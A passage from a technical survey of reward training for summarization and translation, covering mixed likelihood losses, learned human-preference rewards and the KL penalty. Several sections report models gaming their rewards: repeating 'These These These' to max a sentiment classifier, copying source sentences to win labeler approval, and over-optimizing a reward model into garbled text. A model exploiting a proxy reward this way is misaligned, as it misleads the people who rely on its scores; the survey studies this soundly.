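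The likelihood share of 30 percent cannot be compared directly with the 0.16 percent of 2017, because the rewards have different scales. Wu and colleagues multiplied each sentence's BLEU score by the length of the reference and subtracted no baseline. For a 25-word sentence with a BLEU of 0.3, the reward is 7.5, and the reward gradient for the first word has a coefficient about 18 times that of the likelihood gradient. This ratio is smaller for later words, because each word is credited only with the part of the score that comes after it. The corresponding estimate for the 2017 loss was 31 to 1, so the two settings are closer than the values of $\gamma$ suggest.

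### Weighted, conditional and random mixtures

Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017), in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, compared different ways of combining the losses. Their reward loss, called expected risk, uses several candidate outputs for each input instead of a single sample. The program generates a set $U$ of candidates with beam search and minimizes

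$$L_{risk} = \sum_{u \in U} \text{cost}(u)\, \frac{p(u)}{\sum_{u' \in U} p(u')},$$

where the cost is one minus the BLEU or ROUGE score, and $p(u)$ is the candidate's probability, adjusted for its length. Training shifts probability from candidates with a high cost to candidates with a low one.

Edunov and colleagues tried three ways of combining a likelihood loss with the reward loss. The first was the usual weighted sum, with a likelihood weight of 0.3. The second applied the reward loss to a training example only if the network's likelihood loss on that example was no higher than that of a frozen, likelihood-trained network, and otherwise applied the likelihood loss. The third chose one of the two losses at random for each example. The table shows test scores for German-English translation of TED talks.

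| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 32.21 |
| Reward only | 32.45 |
| Random choice | 32.61 |
| Conditional rule | 32.79 |
| Weighted sum | 32.85 |

Repeated runs of similar networks had standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.10, so the weighted sum's lead of 0.40 over reward-only training is probably real. Its lead of 0.06 over the conditional rule could easily be due to chance, as could the random choice's lead of 0.16 over reward-only training.

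The likelihood term may have helped partly because the reward loss depends only on the candidates' probabilities relative to each other. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, their shares are two thirds and one third. If both probabilities fall by a factor of 100, the shares and the loss stay the same. The reward loss therefore does not keep the candidates probable relative to outputs outside the set. Edunov and colleagues encountered a related failure when they added the reference to the candidates. The network could learn to give low probability to nearly everything, with slightly more for the reference, and its own candidates deteriorated. A likelihood term prevents this because it depends on the actual probability of the reference words.

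The explanation may also be simpler. Edunov and colleagues started reward training before the network had completed the last phase of likelihood training, in which the learning rate is gradually reduced. The mixed networks continued likelihood training from that point, but the reward-only network never completed it.

They also compared the reward alone with the weighted sum on Gigaword, a dataset of news sentences and headlines. On the validation data, adding the likelihood term raised ROUGE-1 from 36.59 to 36.67, ROUGE-2 from 17.34 to 18.05 and ROUGE-L from 33.66 to 33.98. So the likelihood term lowered ROUGE in 2017, but it does not do so for every task and reward loss. Headlines are short, and these networks gained little from the reward. On the test set, training on the weighted sum with ROUGE-L as the reward raised ROUGE-L by only 0.36 points over likelihood training.

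Even with the likelihood term, the gains depended on the score used as the reward. The network trained on ROUGE-1 gained 0.43 ROUGE-1 points but lost 0.49 points on ROUGE-2, which is more sensitive to broken phrases. Edunov and colleagues did not collect human ratings, so we don't know whether readers would have noticed the difference.

### A sweep over nine summarization datasets

In *RewardsOfSum*, Parnell and two colleagues ran a wider sweep, fine-tuning PEGASUS, a large Transformer pretrained on general text, on nine summarization datasets with five weights. In the convention used here, the values of $\gamma$ were 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. They ran the sweep once with 1,000 training examples and 2,000 updates, and once with all the training data and up to about 12,000 updates. The table shows validation ROUGE-1 for three of the datasets. XSum consists of BBC articles with one-sentence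 summaries.

| Dataset and training | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword, 1,000 examples | 39.24 | 38.97 | 39.92 | 40.27 | 40.91 |
| Gigaword, all data | 28.48 | 39.89 | 41.61 | 43.67 | 42.68 |
| XSum, 1,000 examples | 41.19 | 41.28 | 41.79 | 42.30 | 43.43 |
| XSum, all data | 23.04 | 34.02 | 35.56 | 38.84 | 41.60 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, 1,000 examples | 40.30 | 39.47 | 39.79 | 40.44 | 40.98 |
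| CNN/Daily Mail, all data | 3.50 | 15.37 | 24.36 | 29.17 | 35.56 |

The weight made little difference in the short runs, but in the long runs a high weight on the reward ruined the network, and the damage was usually worse on datasets with longer summaries. A ROUGE-1 of 3.50 on CNN/Daily Mail means that the summaries shared almost no words with the references. Since the reward was ROUGE itself, a score this low shows that training failed, not that the network learned to raise its score by writing less readable summaries.

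The likelihood weight can't be the only reason. If a sampled summary and its baseline differ by 0.05, then at $\gamma = 0.9$ the reward coefficient is about half the likelihood coefficient. Even if the program used the full ROUGE score without a baseline, a score of 0.40 would make the reward coefficient only 3.6 times the likelihood coefficient. Both ratios are far below the 31 to 1 of the 2017 training, which worked. But Parnell and colleagues used one example per update instead of 50, and a learning rate five times as high as in the second stage of the 2017 training, so each update was larger and much noisier. Their program also predicted each word of a "sampled" summary from the preceding words of the reference, so the network was rewarded for sequences it had not generated from its own preceding words.

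They chose $\gamma = 0.1$ for most of the datasets and 0.3 for the others. Since 0.1 was the lowest value they tried, the best one may have been lower, or even zero. In their main experiments, they first fine-tuned PEGASUS by likelihood, then trained it on the mixed loss with other versions of the reward loss. One version, for example, ignores every sample that scores no higher than the baseline. Training was now stable, but the gains were small. On CNN/Daily Mail with all the training data, ROUGE-1 rose from 40.58 to between 40.84 and 40.88, while ROUGE-2 fell from 18.15 to 17.91 or lower.

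Each validation score comes from a single run, and Parnell and colleagues measured only ROUGE and the share of new phrases. No published summarization study seems to vary $\gamma$ over a range and have people rate the summaries at each value. The closest is still the 2017 experiment by Paulus and colleagues, who collected ratings at $\gamma = 0$, 0.9984 and 1. Readability must fall steeply somewhere between 0.9984 and 1, but nobody knows where the fall begins, or whether a value such as 0.99 would have been better than 0.9984.

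### Ratings with question-answering rewards

Scialom and colleagues had people rate summaries from networks trained with different rewards, and they also changed $\gamma$. They started from a pointer-generator network and trained it on the mixed loss with each of three rewards. One was ROUGE-L alone, and the other two combined ROUGE-L with two scores from a question-answering system. In the "equal" version, all three scores have a coefficient of one. In the "learned" version, they fitted the coefficients to the human ratings from 2017.

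Three English speakers rated summaries of 50 articles.

| Summaries | γ | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 0 | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L reward | not stated | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Equal reward | 0.5 | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Learned reward | 0.5 | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Human-written | | | 7.27 | 7.40 |

The ROUGE-L reward produced the highest ROUGE-L score, but the summaries were nearly unreadable even though the loss included a likelihood term. According to Scialom and colleagues, the summaries often began well and became meaningless as they got longer. ROUGE-2 fell from 17.78 to 16.30, which is consistent with many matching words in broken phrases.

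The learned reward kept readability close to that of the likelihood-trained network and made the summaries more relevant. With the equal reward, readability fell by more than a point, a highly significant difference. Scialom and colleagues attribute this drop to the greater influence of ROUGE-L, whose coefficient is a third of the total in the equal reward and 23 percent in the learned one. Since both networks had the same $\gamma$, the comparison is fairly good evidence that the choice of reward affects readability. It also shows that a likelihood weight of one half does not guarantee readable summaries. However, there was only one network for each reward, and training the same network twice might also give somewhat different ratings.

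Scialom and colleagues also trained networks after replacing half of the training data with texts that had no reference summaries, which gives a rough test of using less likelihood training. Without references, they could compute neither ROUGE nor the likelihood loss, so the networks trained only on the question-answering scores for these texts. Readability was 6.60 when the replacements were social media posts, 6.40 when they were news articles from the validation set and 6.89 when they were articles from the test set, compared with 6.96 for the learned reward on ordinary data. The first two differences are statistically significant. The likelihood term may have protected readability a little, but the reward changed too, since half of the data no longer had a ROUGE score.

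### Does a bad reward explain a high weight?

Scialom and colleagues attribute the lower $\gamma$ to their better reward, and add that with this reward, the likelihood loss is not needed to keep summaries readable. But lowering $\gamma$ from 0.9984 to 0.5 makes the likelihood loss 624 times heavier relative to the reward loss, so the likelihood loss may be why the summaries stay readable. They report no network trained on the question-answering reward with $\gamma = 1$, which would be needed to show that the likelihood loss is unnecessary.

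The larger range of their reward explains little of this change. At a mixing weight of 0.5, the likelihood coefficient is still about five times the reward coefficient, even with a reward difference 3.77 times as large as in 2017. ROUGE-L changed by only 0.50 points with the learned reward and 0.89 with the equal one, which is consistent with the networks having stayed close to their starting point.

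Paulus and colleagues kept the likelihood term in their 2017 paper even though it lowered ROUGE-L, so seeking the best validation ROUGE does not explain a high $\gamma$ there. In general, though, ROUGE's defects could lead to a high $\gamma$ in this way. People who choose the weight by validation ROUGE alone will not notice that the summaries have become unreadable, and will set it too high. They would choose a lower weight if they used a score that falls when the text is garbled.

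Scialom and colleagues also tried a $\gamma$ of 0.9984 with the question-answering rewards, but they report the results for 0.5 because those were better. A lower $\gamma$ might have been better for the ROUGE-L reward too, but they don't report both weights for that reward or say which one they used. If it was 0.9984, the ROUGE-L network differed from the others in both its reward and its weight, and either could explain its score of 2.14. If it was 0.5, the reward is the likelier cause, and a likelihood loss with half the weight did not prevent the damage.

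### Training with a constant reward

The translation studies report gains of a few tenths of a BLEU point, and gains that small may not come from the reward. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* by giving every sampled translation the same reward. Their German-English Transformer scored 30.31 BLEU after likelihood training. Further training raised the score to 30.73 when the reward was BLEU, and to 30.72 when the reward was one for every sample.

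A constant reward contains no information about quality, and its expected gradient is zero, for the same reason that a baseline does not bias the estimate. Individual updates still change the network. Suppose it chooses between two words with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Four times out of five, it samples the first word, and the update raises that word's raw score slightly. Otherwise it samples the second word, and the update lowers the first word's raw score by four times as much. These changes cancel out on average, but most updates favor the word that was already more probable. As one word's probability approaches one, the network rarely samples anything else and the updates become tiny, so it tends to stay there.

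Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect. In their translation network, reward training with BLEU lowered the average entropy of the next-word distribution from 3.45 to 2.82, meaning the probability was spread less evenly. They suspect this explains at least part of the improvement in BLEU, since other researchers had found that more concentrated distributions can improve generated text.

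They also simulated the choice of a single word from a vocabulary of about 30,000. The correct word had a reward of two, the other leading candidates one, and the rest zero. If the correct word started in second place, REINFORCE moved it to first. If it started in third or fourth, it had not reached first after 100,000 updates. The network can only learn that a word is good by sampling it, and meanwhile the more probable words keep gaining probability. When the real network's first choice was wrong, the correct word was outside its top three about half the time.

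Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied with experiments in two settings. In one, they trained a network by likelihood on TED talks and then trained it with the reward on the same data. In the other, they trained it by likelihood on a news translation dataset and then used the reward to adapt it to TED talks. The scores are BLEU, averaged over three runs of reward training.

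| Training | Same data | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Expected risk, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |

In the new domain, the BLEU reward added between 2 and 7 points. The constant reward lowered the score during training, and with a learning rate ten times smaller it added only 0.09. Yet it raised the average probability of the most likely word by 115 percent, compared with 89 percent for the BLEU reward. A more concentrated distribution therefore does not improve translations by itself.

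The result is less clear on the original data. The BLEU reward gained only 0.12 points without a baseline, and the constant reward barely changed the network, so this was a weak test of peakiness. Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest that a network has little left to learn from rewards on data it has already been trained on, as in the experiment by Choshen and colleagues, and that a constant reward can look competitive when the true gain is so small.

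The peakiness effect does not obviously explain the results of the translation sweeps. Wu and colleagues found that reward training worked equally well with and without a learned baseline. But in the experiment by Choshen and colleagues, subtracting a baseline that brought the average reward to zero stopped the network from learning, which is one of their reasons for suspecting peakiness. In the expected-risk loss of Edunov and colleagues, the candidates' shares add up to one, so if every candidate has the same cost, the loss is constant and the gradient is zero.

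A constant reward would have no effect in the 2017 summarization method either, because the sampled and greedy summaries would always receive the same reward. The changes in the summaries were also too large and too specific to come from concentration alone. In both the 2017 experiment and the one by Scialom and colleagues, training on ROUGE-L raised that score by about four points but made the summaries much less readable. When Scialom and colleagues used a different reward, the summaries remained readable, though a heavier likelihood term may have helped.

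The simulations by Choshen and colleagues also suggest a use for the likelihood term besides improving readability. As in the actor-critic translation system of 2016, it can make good words more probable even if the network rarely samples them. This could be why mixing the losses improved BLEU in the experiments of Wu and Edunov. Kiegeland and Kreutzer reached such words another way. They made sampling more random during training, and more of the reference words moved up from the lowest ranks.

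## Human-preference rewards and the KL penalty, 2017 to 2020

The 2017 mixed loss used ROUGE as the reward and a likelihood term to keep the model close to fluent text. By 2020, researchers at OpenAI had replaced ROUGE with a reward learned from human judgments, and the likelihood term with a penalty on the summarizer for moving away from a frozen copy of the model it started from. The penalty came from work on melodies that predates the 2017 paper.

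### A frozen copy as the anchor

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network by likelihood on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. Its melodies wandered, and 63 percent of its notes fell in stretches where the same note repeated too often. They then wrote a reward from textbook rules of composition, such as staying in key and repeating short motifs. They knew that these rules describe good music incompletely, so they wanted the network to follow them without forgetting what it had learned from real songs.

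They therefore kept a frozen copy of the likelihood-trained network, $p$, and trained a second network, $\pi$, to maximize

$$\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi, p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\right].$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new network's probability distribution is from the frozen network's. To estimate it, the program samples melodies from the new network, computes the log-probability of each under both networks, and averages the differences. The divergence is zero if the networks are identical and grows as the new network generates more melodies that are unlikely under the frozen one. Unlike the likelihood loss, this KL penalty depends on the new network's own output.

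The constant $c$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose the frozen network gives a note a probability of 0.01 and the new network raises it to 0.9. The penalty for playing that note is log 90, or 4.5. Jaques and colleagues set $c$ to 0.5, which doubles the reward, so the note needs a reward of at least 2.25 to offset the penalty. As with the mixing weight, the effect of $c$ depends on the scale of the reward. The reward function deducted 100 points for excessive repetition, far more than the KL penalty could offset, and such repetition almost disappeared.

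Jaques and colleagues compared three versions of the method with a network trained on the rules alone. The frozen network gave the rules-only network's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, equivalent to a probability of about one in 38. There were 38 possible choices at each step, so by this measure the rules-only network had kept almost nothing from the songs. The three anchored networks stayed closer to the data, and in 192 comparisons on Mechanical Turk, listeners significantly preferred their melodies to those of the likelihood-trained network. The listeners did not hear the rules-only melodies, so the study does not show how much the anchor contributed to their preference.

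A second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules as strings of characters, showed a limit of the KL penalty. The network learned to get a high reward by writing a single "N" or a long chain of carbon atoms, and Jaques and colleagues had to add explicit penalties for such strings. Carbon is very common in the training data, which may be why the KL penalty had not prevented the long chains. The penalty does little to discourage outputs that exploit the reward if the frozen network already assigns them a high probability.

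### A reward learned from ratings

Böhm and colleagues replaced ROUGE in summarization. They used Chaganty and colleagues' ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each article, including the human-written reference.

ROUGE's reputation rested on correlations between the average scores of whole systems and human ratings. Reward training uses the score of each individual summary, so Böhm and colleagues measured how well ROUGE agrees with people at that level. They counted a summary as good if its average human rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it was among the two best for its article. The table gives the rank correlation with the ratings and, among the summaries that were good according to the score, the share that were also good according to people.

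| Score | Correlation | Good according to people |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 39% |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.26 | 41% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.27 | 39% |
| Learned reward | 0.51 | 56% |

More than half of the summaries that ROUGE ranked as good were not good according to the raters. The references complicate the comparison because each has a perfect ROUGE score against itself, regardless of how much people like it.

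The learned reward is a small network that receives the article and the summary, both encoded by BERT, and outputs a score. It needs no reference summary. Böhm and colleagues trained it on pairs of summaries of the same article, so that the probability of people preferring the first summary is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}.$$

The predicted probability is 50 percent when the two scores are equal and 73 percent when the first is higher by one. Training on such comparisons gave a slightly higher correlation than the 0.49 reached by training the network to predict the ratings themselves.

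Böhm and colleagues then used the learned reward to train Chen and Bansal's summarizer, in which one network selects sentences and another rewrites them. Replacing the original ROUGE-L reward with the learned one lowered ROUGE-1 from 40.9 to 39.2 but raised three readers' average rating from 1.75 to 2.20 on a three-point scale. The readers rated the learned-reward summary higher for 75 percent of the articles and the ROUGE-reward summary higher for 15 percent. The difference in ratings is statistically significant even with only 20 articles, but Böhm and colleagues had also limited the length of their own system's summaries.

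This experiment could not show whether a learned reward makes an anchor unnecessary, because the network that writes the summary sentences stayed frozen during reward training, as in Chen and Bansal's original system.

### The two replacements together

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the network that writes the text and used both a learned reward and a KL penalty. They started from a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model, with 774 million parameters. Paid labelers saw four possible outputs for the same input and picked the best, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The language model then learned to maximize

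$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the score from the reward model, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\rho$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the starting model. They used PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the model.

Ziegler and colleagues scaled the reward to have a standard deviation of one on the starting model's outputs, which makes $\beta$ easier to interpret than the 2017 mixing weight. If training makes a summary 100 times more probable than under the reference policy, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 4.6. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, their value for CNN/Daily Mail, the penalty is 0.46, nearly half a standard deviation of the reward. With a $\beta$ of 0.03, their value for Reddit posts, it is 0.14. They do not explain why they chose these two values.

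They also trained the model to continue passages from books in a positive or a descriptive style. For these tasks they adjusted $\beta$ during training, because runs with the same $\beta$ sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy, which made them hard to compare. They set a target distance of 10 nats for positive text and 6 for descriptive text (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). At each update, they raised $\beta$ if the distance was above the target and lowered it if the distance was below, by up to 2 percent either way.

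Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the KL penalty. It encourages varied output, and it keeps the model's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are reliable. In the style tasks, it also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the labelers judged only style. This last reason is similar to the one Paulus and colleagues gave for the likelihood term.

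To show what happens without the KL penalty, they trained a model to maximize the score of a classifier that labels product reviews as positive or negative. The model continued every opening passage with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97 percent likely to be positive. They also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards variety without favoring ordinary language, but the output was still gibberish. Most summarization papers of 2018 lacked this kind of reward-only comparison, although this one consists of printed samples that nobody rated.

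### Summaries that were mostly copies

For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 human choices for each of two datasets, CNN/Daily Mail and TL;DR. TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") contains Reddit posts with short summaries written by the posters. The main model learned only from the human choices, without reference summaries. The table shows how often a majority of three labelers preferred its summary to an alternative.

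| Alternative | Reddit posts | News |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training on references | 97% | 80% |
| Likelihood training, then human choices | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Ziegler and colleagues' model beat human writers 96 percent of the time but lost to the first three sentences of the source text, which is suspicious. They found that it had mostly learned to copy. It reproduced whole sentences 98 percent of the time on news and 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts. It was selective about what it copied. On news, it copied the first three words of 78 percent of all articles, but of only 1 percent of those that opened with a preamble such as "Winner:".

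They offer two explanations. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and they had told the labelers to penalize false statements but not copying. When the researchers checked 30 news summaries from each model, 29 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 19 from the likelihood-trained one. But some labelers may also have used copying as a quick sign of accuracy instead of judging the whole summary. The labelers agreed with the researchers less often than the researchers agreed with one another.

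The KL penalty did little to prevent copying. Copied sentences are fluent, and the starting model already copied some of the time, so a model could copy much more often without producing text that was very unlikely under the reference policy. When Ziegler and colleagues began with likelihood training on reference summaries, the rate of copying after reward training was only 30 percent on news and 6 percent on Reddit posts. The human-written summaries seem to have influenced the model's style through this starting point, even though reward training included no likelihood loss. However, the labelers liked this model's summaries less, and only 20 of its 30 news summaries were accurate.

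### The sign error

An accident during the training for positive text separated fluency from content even more clearly. According to Ziegler and colleagues, a code change flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model learned to write fluent text with the worst possible content. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the opening was. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after training had finished.

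Their description is easy to misread. If the bug had simply reversed both terms of the formula, training would have maximized

$$-r(x,y) + \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)},$$

which pays the model for moving away from ordinary language. The text should then have become gibberish. The outcome makes sense if the bug reversed the sign of the whole expression $R$ and also the sign of the penalty inside it. The two reversals of the penalty cancel, which leaves

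$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$$

Ziegler and colleagues do not give this formula, but it is consistent with their remark that the model was still "regularizing towards natural language". The penalty kept the text fluent, as intended, but did not make the content acceptable.

### Better labels and a supervised starting point

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the same formula with larger models and more careful labeling. Their main models had 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. The procedure had four steps:

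1. Train a pretrained language model by likelihood on Reddit posts and their authors' summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. This model is the starting point and the reference policy.
2. Show labelers two summaries of the same post and ask which is better. The published dataset has 64,832 comparisons.
3. Train a reward model on the comparisons, with the same probability formula as Böhm and colleagues.
4. Train the summarizer with PPO to maximize the reward minus the KL penalty, with $\beta$ at 0.05.

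Stiennon and colleagues repeated the last three steps with summaries from newer models. Ziegler and colleagues had mostly collected labels continuously during training, which made it hard to notice bad labels in time. Stiennon and colleagues instead sent out comparisons in large batches, trained the labelers and gave them regular feedback. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73 percent).

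Reward training in this setup needs no reference summaries, because the reward model and the KL penalty can score any text. Stiennon and colleagues could therefore use about 288,000 posts for it, compared with the 123,000 that had summaries good enough for likelihood training. A mixed loss needs a reference summary for every article to which it applies the likelihood term.

The labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones in 61 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times as large trained by likelihood alone. The rate for the 6.7-billion-parameter model was about 70 percent, but its summaries were longer than the human ones, and correcting statistically for length lowered the rate to about 65 percent. Length also explained about a third of its lead over a likelihood-trained model of the same size.

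Part of the remaining lead may come from the extra human effort. Labelers spent thousands of hours on comparisons, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have them spend as long writing good summaries for likelihood training. The study therefore shows that likelihood training on Reddit users' own summaries is worse, but not that likelihood training is worse in general.

Stiennon and colleagues also examined the CNN/Daily Mail highlights, the text that the 2017 likelihood term trained networks to imitate. Labelers gave the highlights an average quality of 5.54 out of 7 and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. The three sentences are longer, but they still scored 5.68 after a correction for length. The researchers then looked at 20 cases where labelers strongly preferred the three sentences. In 13 of these the highlights left out a key point, often because they assumed that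 the reader had seen the headline, and in 10 they contained information that was not in the article. Training on such highlights can teach a network to write complete sentences, but it also teaches the network to leave out key points and add unsupported facts.

### Quality against distance

Stiennon and colleagues tested the KL penalty with human ratings, a kind of experiment that is missing for the 2017 mixing weight. They trained several summarizers with different values of $\beta$ against an earlier version of their reward model, then had labelers compare the summaries with human-written ones.

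A little reward training improved the summaries. As the models moved further from the reference policy, the reward model continued to predict improvement, but the labelers' preference for the summaries peaked and then fell. When the models had moved far enough, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. This is over-optimization, in which a proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls.

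The KL divergence from the reference policy was very sensitive to $\beta$. It was 3.8 nats at $\beta = 0.10$, 9.4 at 0.07 and 19.0 at 0.05, so halving the penalty increased it fivefold. At 19 nats, a typical summary is roughly 180 million times more probable under the trained model than under the reference policy, which is a factor of about 1.6 per token for a 40-token summary. The final models, trained on a later reward model, had divergences of 18 and 14 nats.

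Stiennon and colleagues print samples from a model at a KL divergence of 250 nats. Its summary of a post about a broken refrigerator begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Most of the other samples contain the same stock phrases, and many end in a misspelled plea for help, though they still convey the rough gist of each post. The reward model had learned from human comparisons, but after enough optimization, the text it scored highly was about as unreadable as the fragments produced by optimizing ROUGE in 2017. A better reward could delay this kind of failure, but training still needed a constraint to keep the model close to its starting point.

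The curve is limited evidence about readability because the labelers judged overall quality, so it does not show whether the wording or the content deteriorated first.

### Optimizing ROUGE by selection

Stiennon and colleagues also tested ROUGE as an objective without training a network on it. For each post, they sampled up to 2,048 summaries from the likelihood-trained 1.3-billion-parameter model and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. They did the same with their reward models and asked labelers to judge the selected summaries. With ROUGE, quality peaked with fewer samples per post and at a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models, then declined faster.

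This test helps explain the 2017 result. Selection does not change the network, so it can only return summaries that the likelihood-trained model would sometimes write. Even when selecting the best of 2,048 summaries, the KL divergence from that model is only about 6.6 nats. Selecting by ROUGE still gave worse summaries than selecting by the learned rewards, so ROUGE has faults beyond the fragments that appear when a network trains on it. Adding a likelihood term could remove the fragments without improving the poor choice of content.

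Stiennon and colleagues also compared pairs of summaries from the same model. ROUGE agreed with the labelers about 57 percent of the time when both summaries came from a likelihood-trained model, but only about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, when both came from the larger model trained on human preferences. Log-probability under a likelihood-trained model agreed 47 to 48 percent of the time, and the larger reward model 62 percent. The low agreement for log-probability seems to count against the claim by Paulus and colleagues that a language model captures readability. However, log-probability favored short summaries, ranking the longer of two higher only about 30 percent of the time, and the labelers were judging more than readability.

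### Descent and resemblance

The KL penalty and the 2017 likelihood term both keep a reward-trained network close to what it learned from human text, but the citations do not show that one led to the other. Ziegler and colleagues credit the penalty to *Sequence Tutor* and to a 2019 study in which Jaques and others applied the method to dialogue. Stiennon and colleagues also credit the dialogue study. Jaques and colleagues took the idea from KL control, a branch of control theory that penalizes an agent for deviating from a default behavior. *Sequence Tutor* appeared in November 2016, six months before the paper by Paulus and colleagues, so the penalty cannot have originated in the later paper.

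*Sequence Tutor* does not cite Google's translation paper, which appeared two months earlier and used a small likelihood weight. It does discuss MIXER, the actor-critic translation system and the 2016 chatbot. Jaques and colleagues say these systems used likelihood training only to get started, and that the reward then overwrote what the network had learned. This is accurate for MIXER's final stage but less accurate for the actor-critic system, which added a weighted likelihood gradient to the reward training. Dzmitry Bahdanau was the first author of the actor-critic paper and a co-author of *Sequence Tutor*.

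The OpenAI researchers cite the 2017 summarization paper by Paulus and colleagues as a warning. Ziegler and colleagues quote its conclusion that optimizing a single metric such as ROUGE "can be detrimental to the model quality". Stiennon and colleagues cite it as earlier evidence of over-optimization and of the weak link between ROUGE and human judgment. Neither group mentions that Paulus and colleagues had added a likelihood term to deal with the problem. Both groups cite Google's system only as an example of training on BLEU.

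Böhm and colleagues learned their reward partly from summaries generated by the 2017 mixed model, and both OpenAI papers cite their work. Stiennon and colleagues also thank Wojciech Kryściński, who had used the mixed loss with Paulus in 2018, for discussions about experiment design and datasets. He may have told them about the likelihood term, but nothing in their paper indicates that this term influenced the KL penalty. OpenAI later used both a likelihood term and a KL penalty in InstructGPT (2022), a language model trained to follow instructions.

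## How a likelihood term and a KL penalty differ

The likelihood term and the KL penalty both keep a KL divergence low, but in opposite directions. The likelihood term compares the model being trained with human writers on summaries that people wrote, while the KL penalty compares it with a frozen model on summaries that the model being trained has just generated. Each can therefore allow bad text that the other would suppress.

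### Whose text each one uses

Write $p(y)$ for the probability that a human writer would produce the summary $y$ for a given article, and $\pi(y)$ for the model's probability. Averaged over human writers, the likelihood loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[-\log \pi(y)] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how much human summaries of the article vary. Training cannot change it, so lowering the likelihood loss is the same as lowering $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$. For example, if writers produce summary A 70 percent of the time and summary B 30 percent, even a model that matches these probabilities exactly has a loss of 0.61. A model that gives each summary 50 percent has a loss of 0.69, and the extra 0.08 is the divergence.

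The KL penalty has the model and the comparison distribution the other way round:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)},$$

where $\rho$ is the reference policy. Researchers usually call the first direction forward KL and the second reverse KL.

Forward KL weights each summary's term by how often people would write that summary. A garbled summary that nobody would write has a weight of zero, so it raises the loss only by taking probability away from human-like summaries. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that forward KL grows without limit as the model's probability for human-supported text approaches zero. But it grows only logarithmically, so the model can lose most of that probability with little increase in the loss.

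Reverse KL weights each text by how often the model itself writes it. Garbled text adds a lot to the penalty if the model writes it often and the frozen model assigns it low probability, while a good summary that the model has stopped writing adds almost nothing. *ARMOR* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in training reasoning models. With penalties of ordinary strength, the models dropped valid ways of solving problems, which made the forward KL much higher.

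A likelihood term requires reference summaries, while a KL penalty requires a frozen model to score summaries sampled from the model being trained. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that minimizing forward KL requires samples from the target distribution, which are usually unavailable when a formula defines the target. In summarization, the target is human writing, and the reference summaries are the samples.

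Both divergences split into a sum over words. Forward KL adds up the differences in next-word prediction after openings that people wrote, and reverse KL does so after openings that the model wrote. People rarely write summaries that break into fragments, so the likelihood term provides almost no training on how to continue one. The KL penalty still applies there because the frozen model gives next-word probabilities for any opening. But those probabilities may be poor, because the frozen model has also learned mostly from well-formed text. After several stray periods, it may give another one a fairly high probability.

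### The best possible model under each loss

Suppose an article has a finite list of possible summaries, each with a fixed reward $r(y)$, and training can give them any probabilities. Minimizing the mixed loss then means maximizing

$$\gamma \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) + (1-\gamma) \sum_y p(y) \log \pi(y).$$

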